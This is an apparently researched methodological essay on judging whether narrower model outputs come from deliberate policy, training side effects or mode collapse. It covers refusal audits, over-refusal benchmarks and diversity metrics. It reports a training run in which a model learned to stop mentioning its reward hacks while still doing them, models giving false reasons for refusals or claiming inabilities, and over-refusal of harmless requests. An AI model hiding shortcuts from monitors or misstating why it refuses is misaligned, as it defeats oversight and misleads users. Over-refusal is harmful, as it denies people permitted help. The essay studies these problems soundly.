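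Later versions of a specification are poor evidence of earlier intentions. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something inconsistent with its Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. A rule that first appears after a model's release may therefore have been written to fit what the model already did. Newer models comply better in OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, but OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to the related problem of measuring older models against policies written after them.

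Deleting a rule doesn't necessarily mean the developer wants the behaviour to stop. The Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations. OpenAI explains that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so they no longer need the advice.

Summaries of changes can also mislead. OpenAI described the October 2026 revision as retiring most detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that the sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had gone, although traces remained. He objects that neither is a matter of style. If GPT's answers become less inquisitive over the next few releases, people will not be able to tell from the label "style" whether OpenAI intended that. In February 2025, OpenAI stopped promising a blog post for every update but planned to keep publishing the versions in a public repository,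 so an assessor can compare the texts directly.

The October revision makes prediction harder in another way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the five values as a basis for good judgment where instructions don't explicitly address a situation. A specification that relies more on judgment settles fewer answers beforehand. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases, which is what an assessor most needs to know. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

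### From a policy sentence to three sets of prompts

A policy sentence can be tested once someone has written down which requests it covers, which harmless requests resemble them, and which requests are unrelated. An example is the December 2025 rule that the model should refuse to join teenagers in violent immersive role play.

- Named requests: a user who gives her age as 15 asks the model to play a gladiator and fight her to the death.
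- Harmless look-alikes: the same user wants comments on a battle scene she wrote for school, or a 40-year-old asks for the gladiator game.
- Unrelated requests: the 15-year-old asks for a metaphor for time, or for names for a dog.

The assessor should write several wordings of each request, since a small change in phrasing turned a full answer from o3 into a refusal. Two people who have seen neither model's answers then sort the prompts independently. If they disagree about a prompt, such as a request to act out the murder of Banquo from *Macbeth*, it goes in a separate borderline set, because the rule doesn't determine where it belongs. The assessor dates and archives the sets before testing the old and new versions on them.

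Suppose refusals of the requests the policy names rise from 30% to 95%. If refusals of the look-alikes stay at 2%, the policy explains the change well, but if they rise to 25%, the policy has a side effect. If both versions suggest dog names when asked, but the old one suggested forty and the new one suggests only five, the role-play rule can't explain the drop, and the assessor has to look for a collapse or another policy.

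The sets need to be large enough to distinguish a real difference in refusal rates from chance. If two versions refuse equally often, a gap as wide as 2 refusals in 100 versus 10 in 100 arises by chance only about once in thirty comparisons, but a gap as wide as 0 in 10 versus 2 in 10 arises about half the time.

How far the intended narrowing extends depends on whether the policy is a hard rule or a default. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. Constantin reports that under one default in the October 2026 Spec, GPT may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The named requests for that policy are questions on contested subjects that don't ask for a view. The same questions with an explicit request for a view are look-alikes. If the model stops answering those too,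 the narrowing has gone beyond the policy.

Researchers have built benchmarks of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and an assessor can draw look-alikes from them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, about 1,000 of them especially hard. In its tests, models that refused more of the truly toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so tightening a safety policy can be expected to cause some unintended refusals. Both benchmarks have been public for years and developers may have trained on them, so an assessor should add new prompts.

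Developers sometimes supply look-alikes themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer gives the plan, and the answer marked as a violation first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI has therefore already classified it as a mistake if a new GPT model starts to lecture such users.

More recently, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that marks text as harmful. OpenAI describes neutral accounts of violence in context as acceptable. Yet when the researchers ran Wikipedia articles through the filter, 81.5% of the flagged articles were marked for violence, including a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Since OpenAI had put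 the boundary in writing, there is good reason to call flagging such passages a side effect.

### Checking announcements against refusals

Dai and colleagues wanted to know whether an outsider could detect policy changes, including unannounced ones. Their system, AI Watchman, covers 421 social issues: 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page, and it gave DeepSeek a Chinese translation as well. They counted a response as a refusal if the model failed to repeat the page and used a listed refusal phrase, or if it returned an error message.

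Refusal rates were low because encyclopedia articles are mostly harmless. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often than its predecessors, and Dai and colleagues interpret the drop from 3.9% to 1.2% as confirmation.

However, the lower refusal rate may be weak evidence of a change in policy. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. If those shares apply to the overall rates, excluding refusals that cite length leaves both models at between 1.1% and 1.2%, so nearly all of the improvement would come from fewer refusals citing length. The count also omits answers that fall short without an explicit refusal, such as an unrequested summary or a text that breaks off partway. Dai and colleagues describe these as increasingly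 common in newer models like GPT-5, and safe completion encourages some of them. The 1.2% figure could therefore make GPT-5 seem more forthcoming than it is.

The audit also found two rises in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had at most ten pages, so this was a change of at most four pages. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from zero to 20% because it refused two pages it had previously repeated, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate in the same category reached 30%.

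Single runs are weak evidence for such findings. Across the audit, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the pages (5.55%), a larger share than its average refusal rate. Dai and colleagues therefore sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Result of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 refusals |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 explicit refusals, 12 indirect ones |
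| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 refusals |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | No refusals |

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, and that the regular audit had missed one page that the model usually refused. They don't measure the increase in refusals, because nobody had made 100 runs in July. But if GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" three times out of four, it would have repeated the page in three successive rounds less than 2% of the time. That supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that refusals on abortion probably increased. The evidence is much weaker on Israel, and for GPT-5, where it consists of two pages with no reported reruns.

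The cause is unknown. A bill allowing private lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication passed in Texas on 3 September, and ceasefire negotiations in Gaza were in the news in late August. But OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject, and Dai and colleagues write that they "can only speculate". They add that randomness or some other update might have produced the patterns. On Israel, only the older model changed, which seems to count against a company-wide policy, though OpenAI may have been trying out a change on one model first. Timing alone doesn't establish a policy change, so an assessor should record both rises as unexplained.

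DeepSeek's refusals are easier to explain. It refused 30.9% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, averaged over the two languages, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which gives the company a reason to block such pages. Many of the refusals came as an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a deliberately built filter rather than behavior learned in training. The refusals were also consistent, with only seven English pages and three Chinese pages treated differently between rounds.

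Even here, the law doesn't say which pages a company must block, and counting refusals doesn't capture everything the company does. When Dai and colleagues tested DeepSeek on Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but not in Russian. By April, when asked to repeat the English Wikipedia text, it instead produced a text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which an auditor counting only refusals would have recorded as an improvement.

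Audits of this kind are affordable but not cheap. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on the OpenAI and DeepSeek models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that routine reruns could multiply that cost by a hundred. A sensible compromise is to run every prompt once, then repeat only the prompts whose answers changed, along with some whose answers did not, as controls.

### Reasons given by models and developers

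The reason a model gives for refusing is not reliable evidence of its developer's policy. GPT-4.1 told Dai and colleagues that the page on the persecution of Uyghurs was too long to be practical to repeat, but it had repeated more than 380 longer pages. Models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences explicitly permit copying with attribution, and GPT-5 said some events were too recent for it to verify, but repeated other pages about equally recent events. Dai and colleagues conclude that models have learned to use such explanations when refusing, and that the explanations don't reliably describe what caused the refusal. The same caution applies to GPT-5's refusal to repeat "Medical abortion" on the grounds that it contained "detailed medical instructions or dosages". That may be the true reason, and it would suggest a medical safety rule that applied too broadly, but the message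 alone can't establish that.

Claims of inability deserve the same caution. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) analysed an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily evaluated outside companies, including fictional ones. When asked for the same kind of analysis of its own provider, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it needed internal documents. A single conversation can't show how common this is, and Lee draws no conclusion about whether the provider intended it. But the comparison is a good test of a stated inability, because the model had just done the same kind of analysis for other companies.

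Explanations from developers are stronger evidence, particularly when they admit a mistake or come with data. OpenAI had nothing to gain from disclosing that it had cut a reasoning setting by accident, and it backed its account of the goblin metaphors with an audit of its training rewards. If a company responds to a public complaint by saying only that a change was "for safety", that is weaker evidence, because it may be citing a policy after the fact to explain an effect it never planned. Investigators can check this by looking for the policy in documents from before the complaint.

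A developer's response to a change can be better evidence of its intent than its explanation. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI did not want that effect. Leaving a change in place is much weaker evidence that a developer wanted it, since the developer may not have noticed it.

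### A penalty on the wrong text

Sometimes a developer narrows what a model writes without having a policy of doing so and without the model collapsing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Google's policy is not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, because a model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them.

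Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

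This case comes closest to a side effect of policy. It was not policy narrowing, because Google did not want the model to discuss its shortcuts less, and it was not mode collapse, because the penalty pushed down one particular kind of statement. It differs from the goblin case, in which the goblins spread from a reward that OpenAI had applied where it meant to. Here the training signal was attached to the wrong text, so the remedy was to correct the training setup and leave the policy alone.

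Someone who saw only the model's reasoning would have noticed fewer mentions of shortcuts and might well have concluded that the model had become more honest. Google could find the real cause only because it had the records of the training run and a second run for comparison. An assessor inside a company should therefore keep the settings of each training run in the same dated record as the policies. An outside assessor who finds no policy behind a narrowing has to consider a mistake of this kind before concluding that the model has collapsed.

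## Measuring variety prompt by prompt

Once an assessor has archived three sets of prompts (requests that the policy names, harmless look-alikes and unrelated requests), they can send each prompt to both versions of the model many times and measure how much the answers vary. Each prompt should get its own score, because very different causes can produce the same average.

Suppose a refusal policy names 20 of 100 prompts, and the old version gives an effective number of 5 answers to each of the 100. If the new version refuses those 20 every time and answers the rest as before, the average falls to 4.2, which the policy would explain. The average also falls to 4.2 if every prompt drops from 5 to 4.2, but the policy would not explain that.

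### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

An early study of preference tuning, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured two kinds of variety. The researchers drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Let $D$ be any measure of how varied a set of texts is, $O_i$ the 16 answers to prompt $i$, and $o_i$ the first of those answers. Then

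$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}D(O_i),\qquad D_{\text{across}}=D(\{o_1,\dots,o_{500}\})$$

A model that always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and "river" when asked for a metaphor has no variety within prompts but plenty across them. Kirk and colleagues found that, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF substantially reduced variety within prompts but reduced variety across prompts only on some measures. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the loss within prompts appeared in summaries of Reddit posts, but that there was no meaningful difference in instruction following. These models are long out of date, but the distinction is still useful. If variety across prompts falls, the model has started to give the same text whatever the question, such as a stock opening or refusal.

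### Turning a set of answers into a number

The simplest measure is the mean distance between pairs of answers. An embedding model, a separate network, converts each answer into a list of numbers $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For $k$ answers to one prompt,

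$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

This measure is easy to compute but insensitive when there are many answers. If a model gives $m$ completely different answers equally often, two answers drawn at random differ with probability $1-1/m$. If such a model loses ten of its twenty answers, the measure only falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

The effective number of answers, $e^H$, would fall from 20 to 10 in that case, but somebody first has to sort the answers into groups that count as the same. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, avoids the sorting. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ answers, in which each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

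$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. When every pair of answers is either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues are the shares, and the score equals $e^H$.

With real embeddings, the score is much harder to read as a count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If ten such answers all have that similarity to one another, one eigenvalue is 0.73 and the other nine are 0.03 each, which gives a Vendi score of 3.2. An assessor who read that score as a count would report about three ideas instead of ten. The difference between two versions' scores is more informative than either score alone.

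For questions about the tail, a variant is more useful. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q=\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Scores of low order are more sensitive to rare items, and the score of infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the model that names oak 91% of the time and nine other trees 1% of the time each, the effective number is 8.2 at an order of 0.1, 1.6 at an order of 1 and 1.1 at infinite order. If a new version stopped naming the nine rare trees, the low-order score would fall from 8.2 to 1, while the infinite-order score would fall only from 1.1 to 1.

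Scores based on normalised entropy are less suitable for comparing versions. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, define topic diversity as the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of different topics that appear. By that definition, a model that writes equally often about two topics gets the same score, 1, as a model that writes equally often about twenty.

### Separating the prompt's contribution from the model's

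Developers often have logs of many different prompts with one answer each. The ordinary Vendi score of such a log is high even for a collapsed model, because the users supplied the variety. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, correct for this with a second table, $K_T$, of the similarities between the prompts. They multiply it entry by entry with the table for the answers, $K_X$, so that two answers count as alike only to the extent that their prompts are alike too. They then subtract the entropy of the prompts:

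$$\mathrm{VS}(X\mid T)=\exp\Bigl(H\bigl(\tfrac1n K_X\odot K_T\bigr)-H\bigl(\tfrac1n K_T\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a table's eigenvalues. The ordinary Vendi score is this conditional score multiplied by an information score, which measures how much the answers depend on the prompts.

Suppose a model answers fifty unrelated prompts ten times each. If it repeats one answer for each prompt, and that answer differs from prompt to prompt, the ordinary score is 50, the conditional score is 1 and the information score is 50. If it gives the same refusal every time, all three scores are 1. The conditional score is the same in both cases, but the information score distinguishes them.

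Jalali and colleagues tested the method on an image generator with up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts left the animal open, both the ordinary and the conditional scores rose as more kinds appeared. When the prompts named the animal, the ordinary score still rose, but the conditional score barely did. They also had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.3 increased the conditional score from 45.4 to 49.6. A difference of a few per cent between two versions could therefore easily come from sampling settings.

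The method needs a lot of data. In the paper's image tests, the exact score had not settled at 25,000 samples, and an approximation needed about 15,000. An assessor who can repeat prompts has little reason to use it. The score is also an average across prompts. For unrelated prompts with the same number of answers each, it equals the geometric mean of their separate Vendi scores. Anyone who applies it to logs should therefore compute it separately for the named requests, the look-alikes and the rest.

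### How refusals distort the score

Suppose the old version answers a prompt ten times and gives five different answers twice each, for an effective number of 5. The new version refuses six times and gives four different answers once each. If all the refusals count as one answer, the shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, and the effective number is 3.4. If the refusals are excluded, it is 4.0. If the model words every refusal differently and the assessor counts exact wordings, it is 10. The same ten responses can therefore look like a loss of about a third, a loss of a fifth or a doubling.

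Even 4.0 is misleading, because four samples can contain at most four distinct answers, and the old version had ten samples to the new version's four. A fair comparison repeatedly draws four of the old version's ten answers at random and averages the number of distinct answers. That average is 3.2, so these samples show no sign of narrowing when the new version does answer, and the whole change is in the refusal rate.

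It's best to report two numbers for each prompt: the share of refusals, and the effective number among an equal count of real answers from each version. To get equal counts, the assessor can keep sampling until both versions have given, say, fifty real answers. Partial answers, such as safe completions, need their own category. If six of ten replies are the same general warning, counting them as ordinary answers makes an intended policy look like unintended collapse onto one answer.

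### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The much-cited study that Schaeffer and colleagues rechecked is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). It is an example of how much a conclusion about variety can depend on the comparison used. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended questions that real users had asked GPT-4 and selected 100 for testing. For the main analysis, they drew 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models and computed the average similarity between answers to the same question.

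For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity among the model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models sometimes produced the same motto word for word. When the models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two groups on a plot, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat themselves and each other, and warned that people who rely on them may come to think more alike.

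For reference, they used the similarity between answers to different questions, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. The distinction matters because two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, even when they have no ideas in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter baseline from the original models' answers, using only pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For another 15, Claude Fable 5 read the answers and labelled the main idea of each, and they paired answers with different labels. The pairs from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs with different labels had a median of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8.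 In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs had exceeded that threshold.

That excess may understate how much the models converge, because the stricter baseline also consists of text written by language models. If the models share a style, even answers with different ideas will be more similar, which raises the baseline.

The metaphors were concentrated differently than first reported. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors and in 90.2% of the metaphors from the original study's models that Schaeffer and colleagues could obtain. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older models' metaphors, so there was one dominant image, many rare ones and no second cluster.

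Most of the rare images came from replies that offered a list. The effective number of images was 6.23 over all 750 replies from the newer models, but 1.86 among the 617 that gave a single metaphor. Of the 37 images that appeared, 26 never occurred in a single-metaphor reply. A user who receives one metaphor is therefore less likely to see time compared to a pickpocket or a glacier than you would expect from the pooled figures. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics tested, so it is a poor example to generalise from.

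Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot to test whether models' answers are less varied than people's. They dropped the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Comparing two versions of one model avoids part of this problem. The old version's answers to the same prompts serve as the baseline, and the shared topic raises the similarity of both sets. But a new house style in the later version can still make its answers more similar without any loss of ideas, so embedding scores need to be checked against labelled ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a Vendi-like measure of each model's variety rose by 66%, while the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be chance. The choice of measure can even reverse a result. *Where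 does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that one model's stories became more varied in vocabulary but less varied in meaning during post-training.

### One long answer that covers several views

A model can show variety by giving different views in different answers, which researchers call distributional pluralism, or by setting out the range of reasonable views in one answer, which they call Overton pluralism. Training can replace one kind with the other. Suppose the old version of a model argues for a proposal in half its answers and against it in the other half, while the new version always presents both cases. The effective number falls from 2 to 1 if we count whole answers, but stays at 2 if we count arguments.

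Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base model of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, with five answers to each. The average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, whereas most of the chat model's answers presented both sides.

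On 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues also looked for content that the base model produced and the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated most of it as unhelpful, and they concluded that training had discarded little of value. Their evidence is limited. With five samples per question, a view that the base model expresses once in a hundred answers has only a 5% chance of appearing, so the study probably missed most views that rare. GPT-4 also judged both whether content was missing and whether it was useful. The result may not hold for current models, which are several generations newer.

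An assessor can measure both kinds of variety by counting the distinct views or suggestions in each answer and across the whole set. If the count per answer rises while the total stays the same, the model is putting more of its existing range into each answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on the request. Someone deciding how to vote in a referendum is probably better off with both cases in one answer, but someone who asked for one poem doesn't want five. The kind of prompt also helps identify the cause. A policy of balance would explain a shift towards presenting both sides of contested questions, but not a change in the range of metaphors.

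### Comparing variety with a target

Variety can be too high as well as too low. When there is a target distribution, such as the answers of survey respondents, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the difference through collisions. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$$

The inverse of the collision probability, $1/C$, is another effective number of answers, equal to 5 when five answers are equally common. The collision gap is the model's collision probability minus the target's. A positive gap means the model's answers repeat more often than the target population's, and a negative gap means they are too varied. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the target's, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the target. For longer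 texts, the average similarity of two answers replaces the chance of an exact match.

The paper tested four small chat models before any further training. Three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from large opinion surveys, so they repeated themselves too much. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 compared with solutions by human programmers, so at least one model was more varied than the humans. A model can therefore be collapsed on one kind of task but not on another.

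The paper also proves a limit on the gap. If $p$ is the target and $q$ the model,

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where KL is the same kind of divergence that serves as a penalty in preference tuning. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. If the target has five equally common answers, the model must then have an effective number of at least 3.3.

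The gap can be zero even when the answers differ. In a survey question reproduced in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, 100 people named something people read besides books. Magazines got 49 answers, newspapers 43, road signs 4 and billboards 2. A model that answered "road signs" 49% of the time, "billboards" 43%, "magazines" 4% and "newspapers" 2% would have the same collision probability. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, would be 0.86. For ordered answers, such as levels of priority for education spending, the Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability has to move.

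What counts as a gap depends on the target. Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to always decline to say which party it favours, and the chatbot does so. The collision gap is large if the target is survey respondents' answers, but zero if the target is the developer's policy. An assessor should therefore write down the target for each set of prompts before measuring, and should use human answers as the target only where the model is supposed to resemble people.

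### Settings to hold constant

Lowering the temperature can look almost exactly like mode collapse. At a temperature of $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. For one-word answers, a temperature below 1 has the same form as typicality bias, which also raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose a model names oak half the time and five other trees 10% of the time each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises oak's share to 83% and cuts the effective number from 4.5 to 2.1, with no change to the model.

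Many tests also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. Jiang and colleagues set this total to 0.9, so a model that gives oak a 91% probability names oak every time. A test of rare answers should therefore set top-p to 1. Providers don't always allow the same settings. Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for Anthropic's models because Anthropic advises against setting both temperature and top-p.

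The chat template, which is easier to overlook, is the set of markers that software puts around a user's message to show the model who is speaking and where its reply should begin. Yun and colleagues gave five small chat models the same tasks at the same temperature, both with the full template and as a plain instruction. The plain instruction produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story completions by Qwen2.5-7B, the mean distance between answers rose from 0.18 with the template to 0.37 without it. Keeping the words "user" and "assistant" but removing the special markers restored only part of the variety.

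Some of that extra variety may be worse answers, since Yun and colleagues also found that models do better on structured tasks when the format matches their training. An assessor would have to filter for quality to find out. Even so, a changed template can account for a large difference between versions. Templates also complicate every comparison with a base model, which normally has none. The safest course is to test each version with the template its users get, and then test both with the same plain instruction.

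The system prompt also has to be the same for both versions, or absent from both, because a single sentence about a poet changed the scores so much. Length needs checking because it can affect similarity by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings that changed the median answer length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. They could rule out length as the explanation because the most effective rewording produced the shortest answers. If a new version writes much longer answers than the old one, the assessor can limit the comparison to answers of similar length or cut all answers to the same number of words.

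Embedding models differ in what they treat as similar, so both versions must be measured with the same one. Repeating the measurement with a second embedding model is an easy way to check the result. Both versions also need the same number of samples, which should depend on what is being tested. Ten samples per prompt are enough to notice that a model now gives the same answer nearly every time, but too few to tell whether a rare answer has disappeared. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten samples, and it takes about 300 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

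## Comparing models at equal ability

Even when an assessor holds every setting constant, a new version's answers may vary less only because it makes fewer mistakes. Most questions have few right answers and many wrong ones, so a model that makes more mistakes tends to score higher on diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes base models as varied but low in quality, and models trained to be assistants as less varied but higher in quality. A raw comparison of their diversity therefore doesn't separate differences in range from differences in ability.

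Differences in ability can also confuse the comparison in the other direction. A weaker version may run out of space before it reaches an answer, or ignore the requested format so that an automatic grader finds nothing to grade. A more cautious version may decline questions it could answer. In both cases the model seems to have lost answers, even if training hasn't concentrated it on a few favourites.

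### Counting only acceptable answers

Quality-filtered diversity is diversity counted only among answers that are correct or good enough. Suppose an assessor asks each version of a model twenty times to name a country that borders Switzerland. The right answers are Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein. The old version names each of them twice, and also names five wrong countries, such as Spain, twice each. New version A names each of the five right countries four times. New version B gives the same ten wrong answers as the old version, and its ten right answers are all Germany.

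| Version | Correct answers | Effective number, all answers | Effective number, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| New A | 20 of 20 | 5 | 5 |
| New B | 10 of 20 | 4.5 | 1 |

A has lost only errors, while B has lost four of the five right answers. Without the filter, they seem to have lost about the same amount.

For longer texts, Karouzos and colleagues calculate the average distance in meaning between all answers to a prompt, $D_a$, and between the correct answers only, $D_c$. The gap $D_a-D_c$ reflects the variety of the mistakes, and a fall in $D_c$ from one version to the next means the correct answers have become less varied. In the Olmo 3 models they studied, how much of the loss of variety remained after removing incorrect answers depended on the task. $D_c$ needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so an assessor should average it only over prompts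 where both versions have at least two.

### Building a capability-matched probe

Filtering for correct answers isn't enough if the two versions solve different problems. One version's correct answers may come mostly from easy problems with a single obvious method, and the other's from problems that allow several. A capability-matched probe avoids this by comparing the range of the two versions' answers only on problems where their ability is equal. The procedure has five steps.

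1. Sample both versions on a large pool of items, and record correct, wrong, refused and unusable answers separately.
2. Keep the items on which the versions do about equally well.
3. Draw a fresh set of answers to those items.
4. Discard the unacceptable answers, and cut the rest to the same number per item for both versions.
5. Compare variety item by item.

"Equally well" can mean equal accuracy on a single attempt, or equal success within $k$ attempts, known as pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the chance that a random set of $k$ of them includes at least one correct answer is

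$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 20, for example, pass@5 is 45%.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that a model trained to reason at length was right 93% of the time on one attempt, and its base model 56%. Within 16 attempts, each of their models solved 94% to 97% of the problems. Matching on 16 attempts therefore keeps nearly all the problems, while matching on single attempts would discard many of them. With 16 attempts, however, the reasoning model has about fifteen correct answers per problem and the base model about nine, so the fourth step equalises the numbers.

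Pass@k is suitable for matching models on ability, but it is a doubtful measure of variety, because a model that solves every problem by the same method every time scores 100% on both pass@1 and pass@k. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses pass@1 to measure solution quality and pass@k to measure solution variety.

The fresh sample in the third step guards against luck. A version that solves an item 60% of the time will get at least nine out of ten attempts right about once in twenty batches, so a large pool will contain items that seem matched but aren't.

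Comparing models on unequal numbers of answers can badly distort the result. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples shrinks as the sample grows. A model with five equally likely answers scores about 0.45 on ten samples and 0.05 on a hundred. The share of answer pairs that differ doesn't shrink in this way.

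Lowering the weaker version's temperature to match the other's accuracy also cuts its variety, which is what the comparison should measure. Comparing only items that both versions can solve has a limit too, because those items are mostly easy. Karouzos and colleagues found the greatest loss of variety on easier tasks with one dominant method, so a matched set may make narrowing look more widespread than it is.

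### Effective semantic diversity

Shypula and colleagues asked whether preference-tuned models still give a narrower range of answers when only valid answers count. They turned 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks by keeping the description of the input and removing the statement of what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs on every test. The effective semantic diversity of a set is the number of distinct meanings among its valid programs, divided by 32.

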